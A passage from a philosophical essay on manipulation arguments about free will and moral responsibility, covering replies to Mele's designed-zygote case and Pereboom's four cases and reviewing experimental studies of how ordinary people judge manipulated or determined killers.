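Stephen Kearns raises a more basic objection by asking whether the manipulation itself helps to remove Ernie's responsibility. If it does, ordinary determined people differ from him in a relevant way, because nobody has manipulated them. If it doesn't, the argument doesn't need Diana, and there should be people with no manipulator in their past who clearly lack responsibility just because determinism is true. Kearns doesn't think anyone can describe such people without assuming what the argument is supposed to prove.

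Schlosser supports this with cases in which manipulation fails. Suppose Diana gives Ernie roughly the character she intended, but he never does what she created him to do, and at thirty he kills somebody for reasons she didn't foresee. His every act is still determined, yet many people with no fixed view about determinism would hold him responsible. He concludes that successful manipulation, not determinism, excuses Ernie in the original story.

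Todd answered Kearns by distinguishing what makes us notice that Ernie isn't responsible from what makes it true, and claimed that Diana only helps us notice. This is possible in principle, since a dye can reveal a crack in a pipe without causing it. But an engineer can also find the crack without the dye. Schlosser complains that Todd gives us no independent reason to think that determinism takes away Ernie's responsibility, and that someone told that Diana is irrelevant might just as reasonably stop trusting their own first reaction to the story.

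### One puppet or a world of them

Latham and Tierney think the important difference is how many people are affected. Plum is the only person manipulated in Cases 1 to 3, whereas determinism applies to everyone in Case 4. They use this difference to defend P. F. Strawson's theory, on which being responsible means being a fit target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People can stop resenting Plum and go on treating everyone else as before. But if they had to stop resenting everyone, ordinary human relationships would collapse, or at least change a great deal, and Strawson thought nobody could seriously take that step. So Plum's exemption can't be extended to everyone.

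Latham and Tierney respond to the two ways Pereboom could make the cases more alike. Pereboom could suppose that scientists have manipulated everyone, including one another. Plum's situation would then match Case 4, but they doubt that he would still seem blameless. Or Pereboom could suppose that determinism governs only Plum, in an otherwise undetermined world. They allow that Plum might then have an excuse, because he might have less control than everyone around him. But this would not show whether people have an excuse in a world where everyone is determined.

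Latham and Tierney think that if scientists had manipulated 99.9 per cent of people, our practices probably couldn't survive exempting that many either. They have no firm view about where the limit lies. If the figure were half, they think people might or might not end up blaming the manipulated.

This is plausible as a prediction about how people would behave, but it is hard to believe as an account of what Plum deserves. Suppose he has an excuse because scientists programmed him, and it then turns out that they programmed everybody else too. His own life and mind have not changed, so it would be strange if he now deserved blame for murder because the others were also programmed. It also seems possible for everyone to have an excuse at once. If a poison in the air made the whole world permanently psychotic, our practices of blame would end, but that would not make anyone who killed under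 its influence more to blame.

### Constitutive luck

Kristin Mickelson, who had earlier attacked Pereboom's Case 1 under the name Demetriou, thinks that Mele's original argument is invalid. Its premises are that Ernie isn't responsible and that ordinary people in a deterministic world don't differ from him in any relevant way. At most, it follows that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible. Mele concluded that determinism *precludes* responsibility, which means that determinism is the reason nobody is responsible, but the premises leave open that the reason is something else.

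Mele has since given a version with the weaker conclusion, and Mickelson accepts that it is valid. That conclusion is enough to defeat compatibilists, but it leaves open whether the hired killer would be any more responsible if his choice were undetermined. To show that he would, an incompatibilist has to argue that determinism best explains Ernie's lack of responsibility. The consequence argument could supply that step, but then Ernie's case would add nothing to the argument.

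Mickelson suggests constitutive luck as a rival explanation. Ernie didn't create himself, and everything he does goes back to a starting point he had no hand in. Deterministic laws make this easy to see because they let us trace the killing back to his zygote, but a person in an undetermined world didn't create himself either. On this view, Ernie's story vividly presents Galen Strawson's regress, and determinism poses no threat of its own. Mickelson notes that compatibilists would be right about determinism, though the view would still disappoint them.

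Her explanation has the clear advantage of also covering Paru, who seemed to have an excuse although her choice was undetermined. But Fischer's and Wolf's replies to the regress can also be made to her explanation, and Cyr drew the opposite lesson from constitutive luck in Sally's case. Ernie's story gives a compatibilist who has already rejected the regress little reason to reconsider.

### Reduced blame for everyone

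So far the question has been whether Ernie is responsible at all. In 2011 Todd argued that incompatibilists had been trying to prove more than they needed to. Suppose that a witness to a killing gives the killer seven out of ten for blame, and then learns that neuroscientists had programmed him from the start of his life. She needn't drop to zero. If she drops even to six, Todd thinks, compatibilism is in trouble. De Marco and Cyr set out the argument as it applies to Ernie:

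1. If Ernie is less to blame because of what Diana did, then everyone is less to blame if determinism is true.
2. If everyone is less to blame if determinism is true, compatibilism is false.
3. Ernie is less to blame because of what Diana did.
4. So compatibilism is false.

Compatibilism says only that determined people can be responsible, so reduced blame doesn't obviously refute it. Todd thinks it does, because he can't see how determinism could be only a partial excuse. If determinism settles any of a person's character, it settles all of it, and if it removes any of his alternatives, it removes them all. Todd thinks that if such things matter at all, they should remove responsibility entirely.

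Justin Capes has defended the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility but reduces both praise and blame. One possible explanation is that a person who can do otherwise has more control than one who can't, and this extra control makes him more to blame, though he could be to blame without it. Planning works the same way. A killer who planned a murder for weeks is usually more to blame than one who decided on the spot, but nobody has to plan a murder to be responsible for it.

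In *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, Tierney (2012) argues that Todd has helped his opponents. If responsibility comes in degrees, compatibilists can better answer Pereboom's original argument. They can agree that something about Plum's situation counts in his favour, and explain our discomfort at blaming him, without conceding that he is blameless.

Khoury, in *Manipulation and mitigation* (2013), thinks that Tierney's answer fails on its own terms, and offers a parallel argument for compatibilism that he considers just as strong as Todd's. Todd needs to show only that Ernie is slightly less blameworthy, because he thinks that determinism must excuse completely or not at all. On that assumption, a compatibilist needs to show only that some blame remains. If the witness who drops from seven to six is right, the killer still deserves six, so determinism doesn't excuse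 him completely and, by Todd's own reasoning, shouldn't excuse him at all. Since Todd is the one attacking compatibilism, Khoury needs only to show that the two arguments are equally strong.

Compatibilists can also deny that Ernie's excuse would extend to everyone. Montminy and Tinney can do this for the Plum with the button, since their reply in *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness* (2018) relies on how hard the button makes it for him to do right. That reply does not carry over to Ernie, who finds it no harder to do right than his double does.

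If determinism reduced everyone's blame, the hired killer might still be more to blame than the killer in psychosis, depending on how the reduction worked. Suppose that, before any such reduction, r, the measure of responsibility in Nozick's formula, is 1 for the hired killer, 0.4 for the 1996 Campbell, and 0.1 for Calocane. These figures are invented.

- If determinism halves everyone's r, the figures become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The order stays the same, and the hired killer is still ten times as responsible as Calocane.
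- If it takes 0.3 from everyone, with a minimum of zero, they become 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The order is still the same, but Campbell is now much closer to Calocane than to the hired killer.
- If it only prevents anyone from exceeding 0.3, they become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so Campbell's brain damage no longer makes any difference.

Setting a maximum is the least plausible of these, because a man whose brain prevents him from stopping has a problem that the hired killer doesn't have, even if determinism is true. Halving seems the most natural, since determinism applies equally to everyone. The three killers would then keep their order, and a court would mainly have to ask whether its whole scale of punishment was too severe. For a responsibility sceptic, every r is zero in the basic sense, so the order disappears, and only something like the quarantine model can justify treating the killers differently.

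### Diana's right to complain

Todd has another argument, about who may blame Ernie. In this version God creates a deterministic universe, knowing that Ernie will kill a man for selfish reasons. It would be outrageous for God to blame Ernie for the killing. Todd argues that none of the usual reasons why someone lacks the standing to blame, such as hypocrisy or having taken part in the wrong, satisfactorily applies to God. He concludes that the best explanation is that Ernie isn't to blame, because his actions were determined.

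In *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* (2018), McKenna replies that the manipulator can't blame Ernie because she intended him to do wrong. This fits more familiar cases, such as that of Billy, who is in no position to reproach Gayle for shooting Gulistan Subasi, although Subasi's family may do so. Matt King adds that Todd's explanation misses what is peculiar about the case. If God can't blame Ernie simply because Ernie is blameless, then nobody else can either, and it would be no more wrong for God to blame him than for anyone else.

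McKenna's explanation fits Diana better than it fits a God who wanted the universe for other reasons and merely foresaw the killing. Still, anyone who knowingly sets a murder in motion is badly placed to complain about it, whatever his aim. Making God the designer also complicates the case, because if God made the best of all possible worlds and the killing was a necessary part of it, it is no longer clear that Ernie did wrong.

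### Ernie in an undetermined world

Diana's plan works only if determinism is true. If nothing settled Ernie's choice until he made it, she couldn't work out from his zygote and the laws of nature what he would choose. She could make the killing more likely but couldn't ensure it, and libertarians can say that this is why undetermined choices matter.

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous. If she gave Ernie free will, she should worry that he won't use it as she would like. Confidence alone doesn't show that someone lacks freedom, since we are also confident that a devoted friend won't poison our soup. But that confidence comes from knowing the friend, whereas Diana was sure of everything Ernie would do before he existed. Todd's argument works best against compatibilists who believe that determined people can do otherwise. Those who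 follow Frankfurt can agree that Ernie couldn't do otherwise and still blame him.

Libertarians would lose this advantage if a goddess could design an undetermined killer who also seemed to have an excuse. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed attempt to describe such a case, Cyr's story of a man steered by a goddess. They think it will be hard to describe a man who meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems not to be responsible. If the goddess leaves his choices open, he looks like anyone else who has met with tempting circumstances, and if she closes them off, he no longer meets the conditions. So libertarians and compatibilists have much the same problem with people like Paru and Sally, but only compatibilists have a problem with Ernie.

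That may not be worth much, because people are much less inclined to excuse Ernie than to excuse Sally. McKenna advises compatibilists to be cautious about Plum in the laboratory, but he thinks they can say outright that Ernie is responsible. Ernie has lived an ordinary life with an unusual beginning, and most of our experience of blaming people concerns ordinary lives.

Sceptics don't need to show that determined killers are less responsible than undetermined ones. Pereboom uses manipulation only against the idea that determined people deserve blame, and relies on his objections about luck and physical laws to argue against undetermined choices and agent causation. Mickelson's version of the manipulation argument would cover every killer, determined or not, but only for readers who accept Galen Strawson's demand that responsible people be responsible for what they are. Without that demand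 or Pereboom's further objections, Ernie's story could show at most that the hired killer doesn't deserve blame *if* determinism is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

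## Experiments on how people judge these cases

Pereboom's argument works only if readers judge that Plum isn't responsible in the laboratory, and Mele's works only if they excuse Ernie. Neither argument proves this first step, which Pereboom treats as a judgment most people will share. The consequence argument can't replace this judgment because, as Sripada (2011) points out in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, it applies equally to people nobody has manipulated.

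So the argument depends on two factual claims: that people excuse manipulated killers, and that they do so because causes beyond the killer's control determined what he did. Philosophers can check the first against their own reactions, but this is a poor way to check the second, because people are often wrong about what causes their reactions. An experimenter can change one detail of a story at a time and see which changes affect people's answers.

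### The abstract question and the murderer

*Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) describes an earlier study by Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues. Participants read a story in which a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank on a particular day, and he does. Of the participants, 83 per cent blamed Jeremy.

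Nichols and Knobe suspected this account was incomplete. They asked students at the University of Utah to imagine Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. If John decides to have French fries there, he had to make that decision, given the past. Universe B is similar, except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our world was more like B.

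Some of the students then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible. In a shorter version, where Bill stabs his family, the students split evenly on whether he could be fully morally responsible.

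Most people seem to accept that determinism excuses everyone when the question is abstract, but not when it is about a particular murderer. Nichols and Knobe thought emotion might explain this, so they compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, which is deterministic, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, while most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, where human choices are not determined, most said either could be.

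Nichols and Knobe favour the explanation that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but anger stops them from applying it properly. But emotion may be part of judging responsibility well, as Strawson's account of resentment suggests. People with damaged emotional responses sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions, so emotion can't be merely a distortion. Nichols and Knobe reply that this view doesn't easily explain why people hold the tax cheat responsible in Universe B but not in Universe A.

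The questions also allowed only "yes" or "no" answers and were about *full* responsibility. A student who thought determinism reduces everybody's blame a little would have had to answer "no", just like a student who thought it abolishes blame.

### Dr Z's orphan

Sripada tested manipulation directly. He told 240 people, recruited online, about another Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs White, thinks clearly about whether to kill her, does it, and approves of it afterwards. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who wanted her dead, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and raised him to kill her. The other half read that another family adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. Only 36 per cent of those who read that Dr Z had raised Bill agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent of the other group.

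To find out why, Sripada also asked people whether Bill had acted on false information or without knowing right from wrong, and whether the killing reflected the person he was "deep down". The more people thought Bill was misinformed, or that the killing didn't come from his "deep self", the less free they thought he was. Together these two beliefs accounted for 82 per cent of the difference Dr Z made. Compatibilists can accept both as excuses, so Sripada concluded that people weren't reacting to determinism.

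He then gave the manipulated version to 120 more people, with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had received a moral education, knew the truth about Mrs White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. The share who thought Bill acted of his own free will rose to 66 per cent.

Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, disputes Sripada's explanation. Someone may deny that the killing came from the real Bill because she thinks it really came from Dr Z. Her doubt about his deep self would then be a result of what bothers her, not the cause. Björnsson ran a new study and concluded that most of the effect of manipulation doesn't pass through such doubts. He thinks the doubts come largely from a belief that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explain what he did, which would support treating manipulation and determinism alike.

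Sripada's 36 per cent figure concerns free will, not moral responsibility. Björnsson notes that, on average, people still leaned towards calling the manipulated Bill morally responsible. Figdor and Phelan (2015) found that people don't regard free will as necessary for moral responsibility, so an answer about one can't be treated as an answer about the other.

### The pill and the pigeon

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which part of manipulation leads people to excuse the person manipulated. They ran seven experiments with 480 people in each, using six stories with the same structure. In one, a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into the coffee of a businessman sitting next to him at breakfast. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill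 somebody, so he jumps up and knocks the table over, and Cedric falls and dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman jumps up on purpose because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

Murray and Lombrozo averaged people's answers about responsibility, blame, free will and causation on a scale from 1 to 7. The businessman scored 3.5 after the pill and 5.7 after the nut. The later experiments added the features of manipulation one by one:

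- It made no significant difference whether a person or an animal started the chain of events, whether the person acted on purpose, or whether he foresaw what the businessman would do.
- The businessman's score fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.5, if the tourist intended to make him jump up.
- When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score fell from 5.4 to 4.9 if the tourist wanted Cedric dead too.
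- It fell much further, from 5.4 to 3.6, if the tourist used the drug and not the splash of coffee to get the killing he wanted.

The smaller effects deserve some caution. Two of the experiments included the story in which the tourist uses a splash of coffee to get Cedric killed, and the businessman scored 4.9 in one and 5.4 in the other. That difference is about as large as the effect of the tourist's wanting Cedric dead.

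The smaller effects also worked in reverse, from the businessman to the tourist. People held the tourist slightly less responsible if the businessman wanted Cedric dead too, although the businessman's wishes could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. They seem to be committing what Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy, by reducing one person's share of responsibility because someone else has a share too. But the drug reduced the businessman's score far more than anything about him reduced the tourist's.

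Murray and Lombrozo conclude that people excuse manipulated killers mainly when the manipulator bypasses their ordinary reasoning, as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. Determinism doesn't do this, since a person's thoughts are still among the causes of what he does. So people excuse the killer only in cases that are relevantly unlike determinism. This is the best experimental support for a difference between manipulation and determinism. Pereboom can still object, though, because a drug that makes a man desperate to kill is cruder than the button that makes Plum selfish.

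### Tumours and infections

Findings differ on whether an illness excuses wrongdoing as much as a manipulator does. Adam Feltz put versions of Pereboom's cases to ordinary people in 2013. Murray and Lombrozo report that he found a brain tumour reduced the responsibility people assigned significantly less than a person who deliberately caused the same effect. Björnsson found that an infection reduced it as much as a manipulator did.

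If Björnsson is right, most people would agree with De Marco that Natalie, whom the storm changed, has as good an excuse as Sally. But neither result shows how people would compare Sally with Calocane. A tumour or infection that gives someone a murderous desire is not much like a psychosis that convinces someone his family is in danger. Being mistaken about the facts may give the person with psychosis a second excuse.

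### Only Katie, or everyone

Latham and Tierney argued that Plum's excuse can't extend to everyone, partly because he is the only person the scientists manipulated. With Somogy Varga, they tested whether his being the only one affects people's judgments, in *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* (2023). They recruited 400 people online and kept the 273 who answered some questions about the story correctly.

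All participants read about Katie, who decides to kill Mr Plum. She can use moral reasoning to control her behaviour, and she later stands by what she did. In some versions her upbringing determines her behaviour, and in others the past and the laws of nature do. In half the versions only Katie's behaviour is determined in this way, and in the other half everybody's is.

| What determines Katie's behaviour | Agreed that she was responsible | Agreed that she acted of her own free will |
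|---|---|---|
| Her upbringing, and only hers | 76% | 54% |
| Upbringing, as for everyone | 90% | 93% |
| The past and the laws, for her alone | 62% | 44% |
| The past and the laws, as for everyone | 92% | 78% |

People's judgments did not differ significantly between the case where Katie's upbringing determined her and the case where the past and the laws of nature did, but it mattered a good deal whether she was the only person determined. So people treated manipulation and determinism alike, as Pereboom says they should. But they mostly held Katie responsible in both cases, which does not support his argument.

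The upbringing in these stories is a mild form of manipulation, because nobody raised Katie in order to have Mr Plum killed. Latham, Tierney and Varga measure people's reactions but don't try to show that those reactions are justified. People may well suspect that something is wrong with a woman if she is the only person in the universe whose actions are determined.

Latham has since developed a compatibilist theory in his book *Indirect Freedom*, which Bauer (2026) announced in *Hot Off The Press*. The theory treats the ordinary concept of free will as conditional, which could mean that what we count as free depends on what our world is actually like. That would fit people's readiness to call Katie free when everybody is in her position.

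### A goddess tested on the public

In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested Mele's story of the designed zygote. In his first main study, 532 people read versions in which a goddess called Diane foresees what a man named Bill will do on his thirtieth birthday. In one, she creates Bill's zygote knowing for certain that he will kill his aunt for her money. In another, the killing is only 95 per cent likely. In a third, Diane has nothing to do with Bill's conception. Cova also wrote versions in which Bill gives his inheritance to found a homeless shelter.

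Of the people who read that Diane had designed Bill so that he was certain to commit the murder, 88 per cent judged him responsible. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave him an average blame rating of 1.9, compared with 2.7 from people who read that she had no part in his conception. When the story made the killing only likely, the average was 2.2, not significantly different from 1.9. Diane's role therefore reduced Bill's blame a little, but determinism doesn't seem to have been the reason.

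She did not change how responsible people held him for the shelter. Similarly, in Cova's pilot study, Dr Z's manipulation halved the average score for a killing, from 2.6 to 1.3, but hardly changed the score for saving a life. Cova's explanation is that people tend to believe everyone is good deep down, so they readily accept that a manipulated man's kindness is his own but doubt that his cruelty is. Mele's story of Chuck's one good day may therefore be an unreliable test, since people seem inclined to give Chuck credit anyway.

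In a second study, with 1,111 people, Bill merely finds a wallet containing $500 and keeps or returns it. Cova varied separately whether Diane created Bill and whether his act was certain. Neither made a significant difference to the overall scores, and 78 per cent held the designed Bill responsible. Cova also added a story with no goddess, and compared with that story, people blamed the designed Bill who keeps the money slightly less.

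### Less blame, or a divided audience

These averages may mean that Cova's readers gave partial blame, like Todd's witness, who lowers the blame from seven to six on learning of the neuroscientists. But an average can also fall in the middle if half the readers blame the killer fully and half not at all.

Murray and Lombrozo's figures are evidence against a clean split between people who fully blamed the drugged businessman and people who didn't blame him at all. The average rating of whether he deserved blame was 3.38 out of 7, and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 1.87. It would have been about 2.9 if everyone had chosen either 1 or 7, so many people must have chosen something in between.

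Even so, an answer near the middle of the scale may not mean that someone assigns a moderate amount of blame. Most of these scales measure how strongly someone agrees that a person is responsible, so a participant who is certain that the businessman is slightly to blame could tick "strongly agree", while one who can't decide might tick the middle. To test whether people's judgments follow anything like Nozick's r, an experimenter would have to ask how much blame or punishment each killer deserves compared with an ordinary murderer.

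### Choices that make no difference

People who say that nobody is responsible in a determined world may have misunderstood determinism. In 2014 Dylan Murray and Nahmias argued that most people who think determinism threatens responsibility confuse it with bypassing, imagining that Bill would have burned down his house whatever he wanted or decided. That is closer to fatalism, and it would excuse him on any theory. If Murray and Nahmias are right, the answers of the 86 per cent in Utah are weak evidence for incompatibilism.

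One reply, in a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, is that this may be what people really think about human action, not a mistake caused by badly written stories. People say that a computer could work normally in a determined universe but that human action would be fundamentally disrupted. They think that someone there could crave ice cream and give in, but could not resist the craving. The post suggests that people hold an extreme kind of incompatibilism, on which determinism rules out ordinary self-control as well as responsibility.

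People may think this way, but the belief is hard to defend. Under determinism, a man can still resist a craving if earlier events lead him to resist it. Even if Wright's world was determined, he stopped short of killing Theresa Pitkin. Incompatibilists can reply that resistance is real only if the outcome stays open until the last moment. But then people's answers depend on a disputed theory of self-control, so they can't independently support it.

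People who blame the determined killer may have misread the story too. Nearly all the students in Utah thought that human decisions are undetermined, and someone who believes that could easily assume that the supercomputer merely foresaw a choice that Jeremy was free not to make. Latham, Tierney and Varga excluded anyone who didn't accept that Katie's actions were completely determined. That was sensible, but this and their other checks removed nearly a third of their respondents, and those who remained may not be typical.

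### Whether the majority's opinion counts

Mele doubts that untrained people's reactions to complicated theoretical questions matter much. He would rather ask "reflective agnostics", people who have thought hard about free will and remain undecided about compatibilism. Cova replies that responsibility comes from practices of blame that existed before philosophers wrote about them, so it isn't a technical notion that experts discovered. He also notes that Mele expects some reflective agnostics to excuse Ernie for killing his aunt but not to deny him credit for a donation, which is roughly the pattern Cova found among ordinary people. Björnsson adds that philosophers who already have a theory may notice only the features of a story that suit it, so it is useful to check their reactions against those of people with less at stake.

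These are good reasons to listen to ordinary people, but the majority can still be wrong about what people deserve. Nichols and Knobe compare these judgments to judgments of probability, where people can apply their own standards correctly and still go wrong because the standards are faulty. Most people in a slave-owning society may have thought that slaves deserved to be whipped for running away. A sceptic can likewise say that the 88 per cent who held Bill responsible were all mistaken.

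But a sceptic who says this can no longer use Ernie's story to persuade them. The sceptic needs another reason to think they are mistaken, such as the consequence argument or Galen Strawson's regress argument.
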